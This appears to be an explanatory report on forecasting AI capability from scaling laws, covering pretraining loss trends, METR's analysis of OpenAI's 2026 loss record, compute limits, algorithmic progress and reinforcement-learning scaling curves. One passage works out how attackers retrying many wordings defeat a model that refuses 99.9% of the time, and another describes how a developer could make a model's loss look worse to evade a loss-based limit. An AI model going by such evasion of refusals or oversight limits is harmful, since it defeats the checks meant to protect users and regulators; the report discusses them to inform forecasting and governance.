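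They saw the same thing in the language model Qwen2.5 after resetting part of its last layers and training it further on data that included 10% MMLU questions. Of 80 copies with 0.5 billion parameters, some scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while others reached the guessing rate of 25% or more. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format. Resetting a few layers takes much less compute than 80 full training runs, and nobody has shown that complete runs of large models split in this way. If they do, an average score is a poor forecast. If a run has a 30% chance of scoring 80% and a 70% chance of scoring zero, the average is 24%, which no single run would produce.

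The addition experiment also had a real threshold, since single-layer models never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were. Models had to be well above this threshold before most runs succeeded.

### What an average hides

The average loss discards information that would improve a forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* compared three versions of its learned predictor. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.5 points when the predictor received the probability of each token, 1.8 points when it received only their average, and 0.9 points when it received no loss information and used only earlier scores. Average scores also discard information. In the GPT-4 forecast, the average pass rate improved smoothly, but larger models did worse on some individual problems.

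Behaviour that matters for safety does not reliably improve as the loss falls, and a forecaster with only the loss curve could not have told which of the following behaviours would get better and which worse. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, results on one test of gender bias improved with model size, while another test found more bias in larger models when the question was ambiguous. Larger models were more likely to memorise passages from their training data, which is a privacy risk. They could also produce more toxic text, although examples of helpful and harmless behaviour in the prompt reduced this. Larger GPT-3 models repeated common human falsehoods more often, but on a multiple-choice version of the same test, DeepMind's largest Gopher model did much better than the smaller ones.

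Rare failures barely affect the average loss. Suppose a model makes a disastrous error on one token in a million, and each error adds 20 nats to the loss at that token. The average loss rises by 0.00002 nats, far less than the error of any forecast described so far. Testing for such failures directly takes many trials. If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, testers need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

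Attackers make rare failures common because they choose the inputs and can try again. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of getting through. Forecasts are also less accurate over many attempts. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate levelled off at about 10% when models had one or 100 attempts at each problem. With 10,000 attempts, the error was much larger, and forecasting required fitting to models closer in compute to the target. Those experiments tested problem-solving, not resistance to attack, which is probably even harder to forecast because attackers learn from each refusal.

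## Extending trends across years while training methods change

The forecasts described so far compare small and large models trained with the same recipe. Forecasters can't hold the recipe fixed when predicting how good AI systems will be in three years, because by then developers will have more chips, different data and better methods. Instead, they usually plot past results against release dates and extend the line. Unlike a scaling law, the resulting trend combines the effects of compute, data and methods, though it can look just as regular.

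Suppose that better methods make each FLOP do the work that A FLOP did in some starting year. In the simplest model, the loss above the floor is then

$$L - E \;\propto\; (A\,C)^{-\alpha}.$$

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If better methods also make training three times as efficient each year, and the scaling exponent α is 0.175, the reducible loss falls by 35% a year. A forecaster who plots these losses against compute alone attributes the whole fall to compute and gets an exponent of 0.31. The forecaster would then predict that ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 51%, but if training methods stay the same, the cut is only 33%.

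Plotting results against dates does not separate the effects of compute and efficiency. The line would be the same whether compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, or the other way round. The split matters if one rate changes. For example, if compute stopped growing, the yearly fall would drop to 17% with threefold efficiency growth and to 22% with fourfold growth.

### OpenAI's loss record

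In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, which have only been through pretraining, on the same held-out sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss of OpenAI's models fell below 0.8 in 2026, and one model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

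METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to this record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

Under a scaling law with steadily growing compute, a forecaster would expect the loss to fall by less each year, because each year would remove the same share of a shrinking reducible loss. The slow line is also less steady than it looks. At 0.022 a year, it drops about 0.08 between 2022 and February 2026, as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss then barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2,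 almost three years later.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much compute the improvement is equivalent to, because the irreducible loss of this code is unknown. If the exponent is again 0.175, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 3 times the compute if the irreducible loss is zero, 7 times if it is 0.4, and 44 times if it is 0.6.

Part of the pattern could come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for a change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokeniser cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. That could hide progress in the flat years, but it cannot explain a fall that began in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out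 sample is small.

Another objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that recent models train on more code, which gives them an advantage on this test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 downloadable models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and found that the three losses rose and fell together. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI may have changed its data mixture more than the developers of those models did.

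### A backlog or a faster pace

The forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it had computing capacity that its earlier pretraining runs had not used. Both advantages would then have arrived in the same few months. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for another very large run, since outsiders estimate that such a run takes three to four months. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

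The two readings give very different forecasts. The table shows how long it would take to get from 0.76 to 0.70. The middle row assumes that the model at 0.76 existed by September 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4.

| Assumption | Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace since February 2026 continues | 0.156 | 5 months |
| The average pace since GPT-4 continues | 0.043 | 17 months |
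| The earlier slow pace returns | 0.022 | 33 months |

If gw is right, the middle row is probably the best guide once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer, Kaplan, published on 4 December 2026, is a partial check on the backlog explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The backlog explanation predicts a smaller break for a company without a long pause, but it does not explain why Anthropic's loss would fall faster at all. The two companies used different test data, so the sizes of their falls cannot be compared directly.

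Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, larger runs would explain the fall. If they lay well below it, that would suggest better methods or data.

### Capability indices without a matching break

If a lower loss makes models more capable, test scores should have started to rise faster in early 2026 too. METR found no break at that time in either of two indices that combine results from many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its own METR Capability Index.

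In a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that this is because models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Both indices let models write as much as the task requires, so progress in using those tokens can raise scores while the base model's loss hardly moves. The balance between prediction and token use has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. If prediction contributed 2 points a year and token use 12, and later 9 and 5, the index would rise by 14 points a year in both periods.

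The timing fits METR's explanation. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat for most of that time. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. On WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its reports. An index that capped output tokens would test the hypothesis, because if it is right, scores on that index should have begun to climb faster in 2026.

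A trend for the whole industry can also hide what happens inside each company, because the line for "the frontier" follows whichever developer is ahead. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, separates the companies and finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI scores each sped up once, to about twice the earlier pace, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own index since that month and thought that AI assistance with research probably caused much of it, though it had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist asks why it could not instead be the speed-up from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. The cause matters for forecasts because a new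 training method may double the pace once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could go on raising it.

### Two older projections

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers and compared the error of published systems with the compute behind them. The systems varied in year and design, so the fitted curves were trends, not scaling laws. For ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, the group estimated that compute grew as the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. When they instead measured compute from the hardware and running time, they estimated a power of about 14.

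The best error at the time was 11.5%, from about 10²³ FLOP of training. Getting to 5% means dividing the error by 2.3, and 2.3¹⁴ is about 10⁵, so Thompson and colleagues projected 10²⁸ FLOP at a cost of 100 billion dollars. With a power of 9, the factor would have been only about 1,800. An exponential curve fitted the same data about equally well and gave 10³⁶ FLOP. The group did not expect anyone to pay such sums and concluded that progress along current lines was becoming unsustainable and would require much more efficient methods.

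Developers have since paid for far more compute than the 2020 systems used. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 200 times as much as the ImageNet leader of 2020, and in 2024 it judged a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. That is 20 times the amount Thompson and colleagues had called prohibitive. They were right that progress would continue to require more compute, but they underestimated how much companies would spend. A company can sell a language model for many kinds of work, which justifies more spending than a better score on one image test does.

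Epoch AI reached its figure by estimating the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, spread across the US | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
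| Delays within each training step | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was likely to run short first. The estimate of demand starts from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long, so power would have to grow only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. Each of these factors is a trend extended by six years. If runs stayed at Llama's 72 days, the estimate would be 17 gigawatts, more than Epoch AI thought a single location could supply.

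Outsiders can check little of the 2030 forecast so far. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 would put the largest run at about 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, but OpenAI's loss record includes no compute figures to compare with that. If gw is right that OpenAI went two years without scaling up pretraining, a leading developer fell behind the trend long before it reached any of Epoch AI's limits. Epoch AI estimated how much scaling would be possible and left open whether companies would choose to do it.

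### How much better methods contributed

Measuring how much methods contribute requires training old and new recipes side by side. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this with a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest pairing was GPT-2's design with about 9 billion tokens from web pages recommended by Reddit users. The latest text collections draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to select useful pages. Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. They compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests, because loss on any one text would have favoured models trained on similar text.

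At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had the same effect as 12.0 times the compute, and better models the same effect as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Thompson and colleagues had estimated from their time trend that three years of better methods were equivalent to ten times the compute, which would be 100-fold over six years.

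Patel and Han warn against applying their split to large models. A small model has little capacity, so bad text hurts it more, and careful selection may matter less as models grow. Many improvements in model design also do little at small scale, because they are meant to keep training stable and fast across huge numbers of chips, and a seven-hour run on one chip doesn't have those problems.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that the efficiency gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. Developers who kept increasing their compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers gained far less. The largest differences came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers and Kaplan's split of compute with Hoffmann's.

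A small change in the exponent is enough to produce this effect. Suppose an old recipe has an exponent of 0.15 and a new one 0.175, and both give the same loss at some budget C₀. To match the new recipe at a larger budget C, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\frac{0.175}{0.15}-1}.$$

The factor is 3.2 at a thousand times C₀ and 10 at a million times C₀, so no single number can describe how much better the new recipe is.

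An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), considered changing exponents and dismissed them as negligible. It fitted statistical models to published results and found that a model allowing only the exponents to improve predicted held-out results about as well as a model with no progress. Published results are weak evidence on this question because new methods and large budgets tend to appear together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

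*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding and gives an extreme version of it, in which ability equals min(A, T) × T. T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until compute catches up. The paper also offers another explanation for the evidence, which is that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their employers were building at large scale.

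### Limits on compute and on loss

Some laws already use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The 70-billion-parameter example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below both thresholds. Compute is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But as methods improve, a fixed threshold covers fewer models of a given capability. At the rate that Patel and Han measured, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 2 × 10²³ in six years.

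A cap on compute, unlike a reporting threshold, might also slow improvement in training methods. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers need large scale both to discover the most valuable improvements and to benefit from them. But if researchers favoured methods that need large scale only because compute was growing, they might respond to a cap by looking for methods that work at small scale, and the cap would slow progress less.

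Pachocki proposes limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to train a model below a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. A lower loss counts against the limit whether it comes from more chips, better data or a better design, so the limit would not need constant revision as pretraining becomes more efficient.

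Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the test scores of Anthropic's models but hardly changed the loss. Lorica reports that Anthropic also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, which might make the next jump larger.

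Ivanov estimated how much a loss limit could slow progress. Among the 19 downloadable models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year when he compared models with equal loss. The best scores among downloadable models rose by 13.3 points a year. Progress at equal loss was therefore 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%), so a limit would at most halve the pace. He doubts that this figure applies to the leading companies. Under a real limit, they would move money and staff to work it didn't restrict, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

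A developer under such a limit would also benefit from making its model's loss look worse than it is. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to some tokens that occur in ordinary text, so its loss on that text is infinite, even though it could be extremely capable. An inspector would have to look for such tricks in the base model and measure loss per byte of text, so that changing the tokeniser could not move a model across the limit.

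## Reinforcement learning, where the system produces its own training data

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from its own attempts, whereas in pretraining a model learns from text that already exists. The system acts and receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The system's current way of choosing actions is its *policy*. For a game-playing program, an action is a move and the reward is points. A language model's actions are the tokens it writes, and the reward may be +1 if a checking program accepts its answer to a maths problem and −1 if not.

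Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

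### Why the usual accounting fits badly

The standard loss formula assumes that the data stay the same while the model improves. In reinforcement learning, every change in the policy changes the next batch of data, so the data are *non-stationary*. In the main experiments of Khatri and colleagues, the model attempts each maths problem 16 times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If all 16 get the same reward, they teach it nothing. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this is

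$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16},$$

which is almost zero at p = 50%, but 44% at p = 95% and 72% at p = 2%. A set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model masters it, and a count of training tokens does not register the change. Khatri and colleagues left such groups of attempts out of the training batch and permanently removed any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time.

FLOP counts are also a poor guide to how much GPU time a run needs. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it about 6N, so generation should account for a quarter of the computation. Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of the 80 chips in a typical run to generating attempts and 16 to training. Memory bandwidth makes generation slower than its FLOP count would predict, so they measured compute in GPU-hours.

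Reward usually has an upper limit as well. A model can solve at most 100% of its problems, and many training methods level off far below that.

### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the share of problems solved after C GPU-hours as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

R₀ is the starting share, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A and B here are unrelated to the A and B in the loss formula. A method with a small C_mid or a large B is efficient, meaning it gets near its ceiling with little compute, whatever that ceiling is.

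The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. The group set aside 1,000 problems for testing and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 training steps. To compare training methods, the group ran each for up to 16,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to results from the first 8,000 and checked it against the rest.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half of the run followed the curve closely. A power law fitted to the same measurements gave a ceiling of 100%. When the group dropped the first 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed the same. The S-curve also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where the group fitted it to 16,000 hours and extended it to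 45,000.

The 100,000-hour forecast was easier than it sounds, because the measurements already covered most of the curve's bend and the forecast mainly had to continue a plateau. With the fitted constants (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. In the tests on the shorter runs, about 90% of the gain had also been made before the extrapolation began.

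Training can also break down before it reaches the ceiling. The group's first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as a growing number of attempts hit the length limit before the model finished its answer. At the usual batch size, training typically became unstable once 10–15% of attempts were cut off. The fitted curve does not predict such a failure, so a forecaster should track the share of cut-off attempts separately.

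### When the early leader has the lower ceiling

Suppose two training methods start from a model that solves 20% of its problems, and both have a B of 2. The fast method has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow method has a ceiling of 70% and a midpoint of 8,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | 23% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 30% |
| 8,000 | 58% | 45% |
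| 16,000 | 59% | 60% |
| 32,000 | 60% | 67% |

A team that stopped at 8,000 hours and kept whichever method was ahead would choose the wrong one for any run longer than about 15,400 hours. The team could avoid this mistake by using the fitted curves, because by 8,000 hours the fast method has nearly stopped improving while the slow one is still improving rapidly.

Khatri and colleagues found that a setup that learns more slowly can reach a higher ceiling. When they let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, the midpoint of the fitted curve moved from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours and its ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%. If both runs started from a pass rate of 20%, their fitted curves cross at around 40,000 GPU-hours, far beyond the 16,000 of a normal comparison. Larger batches had much the same effect. These differences are not large compared with the noise.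 Three runs of one recipe gave ceilings up to 1.5 points from their average, so the group treats differences of less than 2 points as meaningless.

Most of the other choices they tested changed the efficiency more than the ceiling. One exception was using 32-bit precision in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. In the finished recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so the effect of a design choice on the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe.

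### Whether there is a ceiling in sight

Other developers have fitted a simpler law, in which performance rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles, giving a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this law with the S-curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both laws, then continued training to step 350, by which point the run had used nearly twice as much compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly.

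Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. A line tangent to the slow method's S-curve at 8,000 GPU-hours predicts 62% at 16,000 hours, where the S-curve gives 60%. At 32,000 hours the line predicts 80% and the S-curve 67%. At 128,000 hours the line reaches 114%, which is impossible.

Whether the straight line or the S-curve predicted later results better depended on the training problems. When Cheng and colleagues trained the model on maths alone, later results stayed closer to the straight line. When they added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 maths problems, its results levelled off, and the S-curve did better on several tests and on the average score. This partly contradicts the 2025 study, because a forecaster with only the first 200 steps could not have told which run would flatten. The straight line must eventually fail because scores cannot pass 100%, but it can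 still predict the next doubling better than the S-curve.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as those in training, while Cheng and colleagues also tested skills outside the training data. Cheng and colleagues' forecasts for maths tests were reliable up to twice the compute, but their forecasts for coding and planning were often wrong. Training on maths also made the models worse at some other tasks, and the same maths problems often had opposite effects on a Qwen and a Gemma model.

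Training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. In 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, the average first-attempt score rises from 1% to 45%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems. Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern on several tests, mostly in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. A forecast of the first-attempt score therefore doesn't predict how well the model will do when a user can try many times.

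### Games and simulated robots

In games, the raw score is hard to extrapolate, because learning one new skill can suddenly multiply the points. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, instead measured each system by the least training compute needed to reach the same score. They called this *intrinsic performance* and found that it follows a power law in model size and in the amount of interaction with the game. The best model size therefore also grows as a power of compute. The measure helps a developer choose a model size, but it cannot predict the score, because it expresses performance in units of compute.

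Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They had every trained program play the same 1,024 levels of a game, counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner and calculated ratings from the results. In Starpilot, a shooting game, the rating followed

$$\text{Elo} = 241\,\log_{10} C - 3186,$$

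where C is training compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 241 points, enough to beat the smaller run on about 80% of levels.

The group fitted this law to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and tested it at up to 100 times the largest of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP it predicted a rating of 1,393, and the program reached 1,312. In Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, the prediction was also about 80 points too high. Both ratings were what the laws had predicted for less than half the compute. These forecasts were still much better than extrapolating the raw score, which failed badly in Craftax. The two misses in the same direction could mean that the curve is starting to bend, or they could come from poor settings, since the group ran only the predicted configuration at that scale. An Elo rating is also purely relative, so a forecaster still has to translate it into what the program will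 be able to do.

Craftax was also an exception to the rule that more compute calls for a larger model. Of two models, the larger did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵. The program first learned to fight enemies, then found that entering a dungeon earned more reward and stopped fighting. Zheng and colleagues think this change caused the reversal, because replacing one skill with another required no extra capacity and the smaller model could train on more gameplay for the same compute. They fitted their law for the best model size only to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, where the larger model was ahead again, and it predicted the best size at 10¹⁸ FLOP to within 3%. The reversal depends on the rules of this game, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law can hold for all of reinforcement learning.

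Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, fixed a target score and predicted the data and compute needed to reach it. In value-based learning, a network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The program stores its past experience and trains on it repeatedly, so a developer can save data by spending more compute on each piece. The number of training updates per new step of experience, σ, controls this trade. The two requirements are

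$$D = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad C = 10\,N\,b\,\sigma\,D,$$

where D is the number of steps of experience, D_min the least that any amount of training could manage with, b the batch size, and α and β fitted constants. The factor is 10 instead of the usual 6 because each update needs extra forward passes. The table uses invented constants for a network with a million parameters.

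| Updates per step | Steps of experience needed | Batch size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 256 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| 4 | 300,000 | 181 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| 16 | 200,000 | 128 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

Going from 1 update to 16 reduces the data needed by 60% but takes 3.2 times the compute. This trade is worthwhile for a physical robot, whose experience is slow and expensive to collect, but not for a fast simulator. The batch size falls because more updates on the same data increase overfitting. The learning rate also has to fall, partly to limit loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn new things.

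Rybkin and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks. Fits that left out the two largest budgets gave good predictions of the best number of updates for those budgets. The networks were small and the researchers did not vary their size, so the results do not show how the trade-off changes in a larger model.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Reinforcement learning changes what a model can do without changing the loss of the base model it started from. Kaplan illustrates this with OpenAI's models, using a capability index from Anthropic. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

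| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 17 to 18 points instead of 22, depending on the version of GPT-4o, and the two models' uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain comes from the long reasoning that o3 writes before answering, and these figures cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the extra tokens that o3 learned to use.

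Ivanov's estimate from the previous section gives a rate for such gains, with downloadable models of equal loss improving about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. He fitted a linear function of base-model loss and release date to the capability scores of models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. His estimate of 6.9 points a year has a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

The release date stands in for every improvement except the base model's loss, so the 6.9 points do not measure reinforcement learning alone. All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the first jump from an ordinary model to a reasoning one, which for OpenAI was the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1. The result could also shift noticeably when Ivanov used models from a single developer, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

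## What a system that keeps learning costs over its lifetime

Continual learning has no final training run, so the cost of any single run is a poor guide to what a system will cost its developers. Two more useful figures are the *cost per update*, which determines whether training can keep up with incoming data, and the *cumulative cost* of all updates so far.

In *Continual Learning*, Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) describe the two simplest strategies for updating a model. One is to train it only on the new data, which takes little compute but usually makes it worse at what it learned earlier. The other is to retrain it from scratch on all the data, old and new, which they call current industry practice.

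### Fifty batches

Suppose the data arrive in 50 equal batches, and one unit of compute is one pass of the original model over one batch. Learning each batch once costs 50 units. Retraining on everything at each step costs

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 50 = \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 1{,}275.$$

Compute is proportional to model size times data, so if the model also grows in proportion to the data, update t costs t² units and the total is

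$$1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 50^2 = \frac{50 \times 51 \times 101}{6} = 42{,}925.$$

The last run accounts for only 4% of total spending in the first retraining case and 6% in the second.

*Replay* lies between the extremes. The developer stores earlier data and mixes some into each update. If every update after the first adds as much old data as new, the total is 99 units.

| Strategy | Cost of 50th update | Total after 50 | Total after 100 |
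|---|---|---|---|
| Each batch once | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Equal parts new data and replay | 2 | 99 | 199 |
| Retrain on everything after every tenth batch | 50 | 150 | 550 |
| Replay a tenth of every earlier batch | 5.9 | 172.5 | 595 |
| Retrain on everything after every batch | 50 | 1,275 | 5,050 |
| The same, with a growing model | 2,500 | 42,925 | 338,350 |

Doubling the number of batches doubles the total in the first two rows, roughly quadruples it in the next three and multiplies it by eight in the last. If we split the 15 trillion tokens of the 70-billion-parameter example into 50 batches, one unit is 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP, or just under nine hours on the 10,000 chips assumed earlier. Learning each batch once then takes 18 days, and retraining after every batch takes 465 days.

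Retraining after every tenth batch takes less compute than it might seem, but the model can be nine batches out of date. A claim that continual learning takes less compute than retraining therefore means little without the retraining interval. Testing also takes compute, and the amount can grow with each update even if training compute stays constant. A developer who tests the model on every batch so far after each update runs 1,275 tests over 50 updates.

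### Limits on compute and memory

Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, requires the compute and memory for each update to stay below fixed limits, however long the stream of data:

$$\text{ops}(A_i) < \text{max}_{\text{ops}}, \qquad \text{mem}(h_{i-1}, M_{i-1}) < \text{max}_{\text{mem}} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A_i is the learning algorithm at update i, h is the model, and M is its store of past data. Replay at a fixed ratio stays within the compute limit, but full retraining eventually exceeds any such limit. If the batches in the 70-billion-parameter example arrived weekly, retraining would take more than a week from the 20th batch on.

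Lesort accepts growing resource needs when the number of tasks is finite and reasonably small. His robot system learned three navigation tasks in sequence and kept about 10,000 labelled observations from each, so its stored data grew linearly with the number of tasks. This was sensible because combining the skills in one network took minutes, while learning each new skill took hours.

A fixed memory limit restricts what a system can retain. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives the bound for n unrelated yes-or-no facts. To answer questions about them with an average error of at most δ, a system needs at least

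$$n\,[1 - h_2(\delta)]\ \text{bits},$$

where h₂ is the binary entropy. For a 10% error this is 0.53 bits per fact, so a billion bits cover at most 1.9 billion facts. If more arrive, the error has to rise. Real experience is more repetitive than this, which leaves room for compression.

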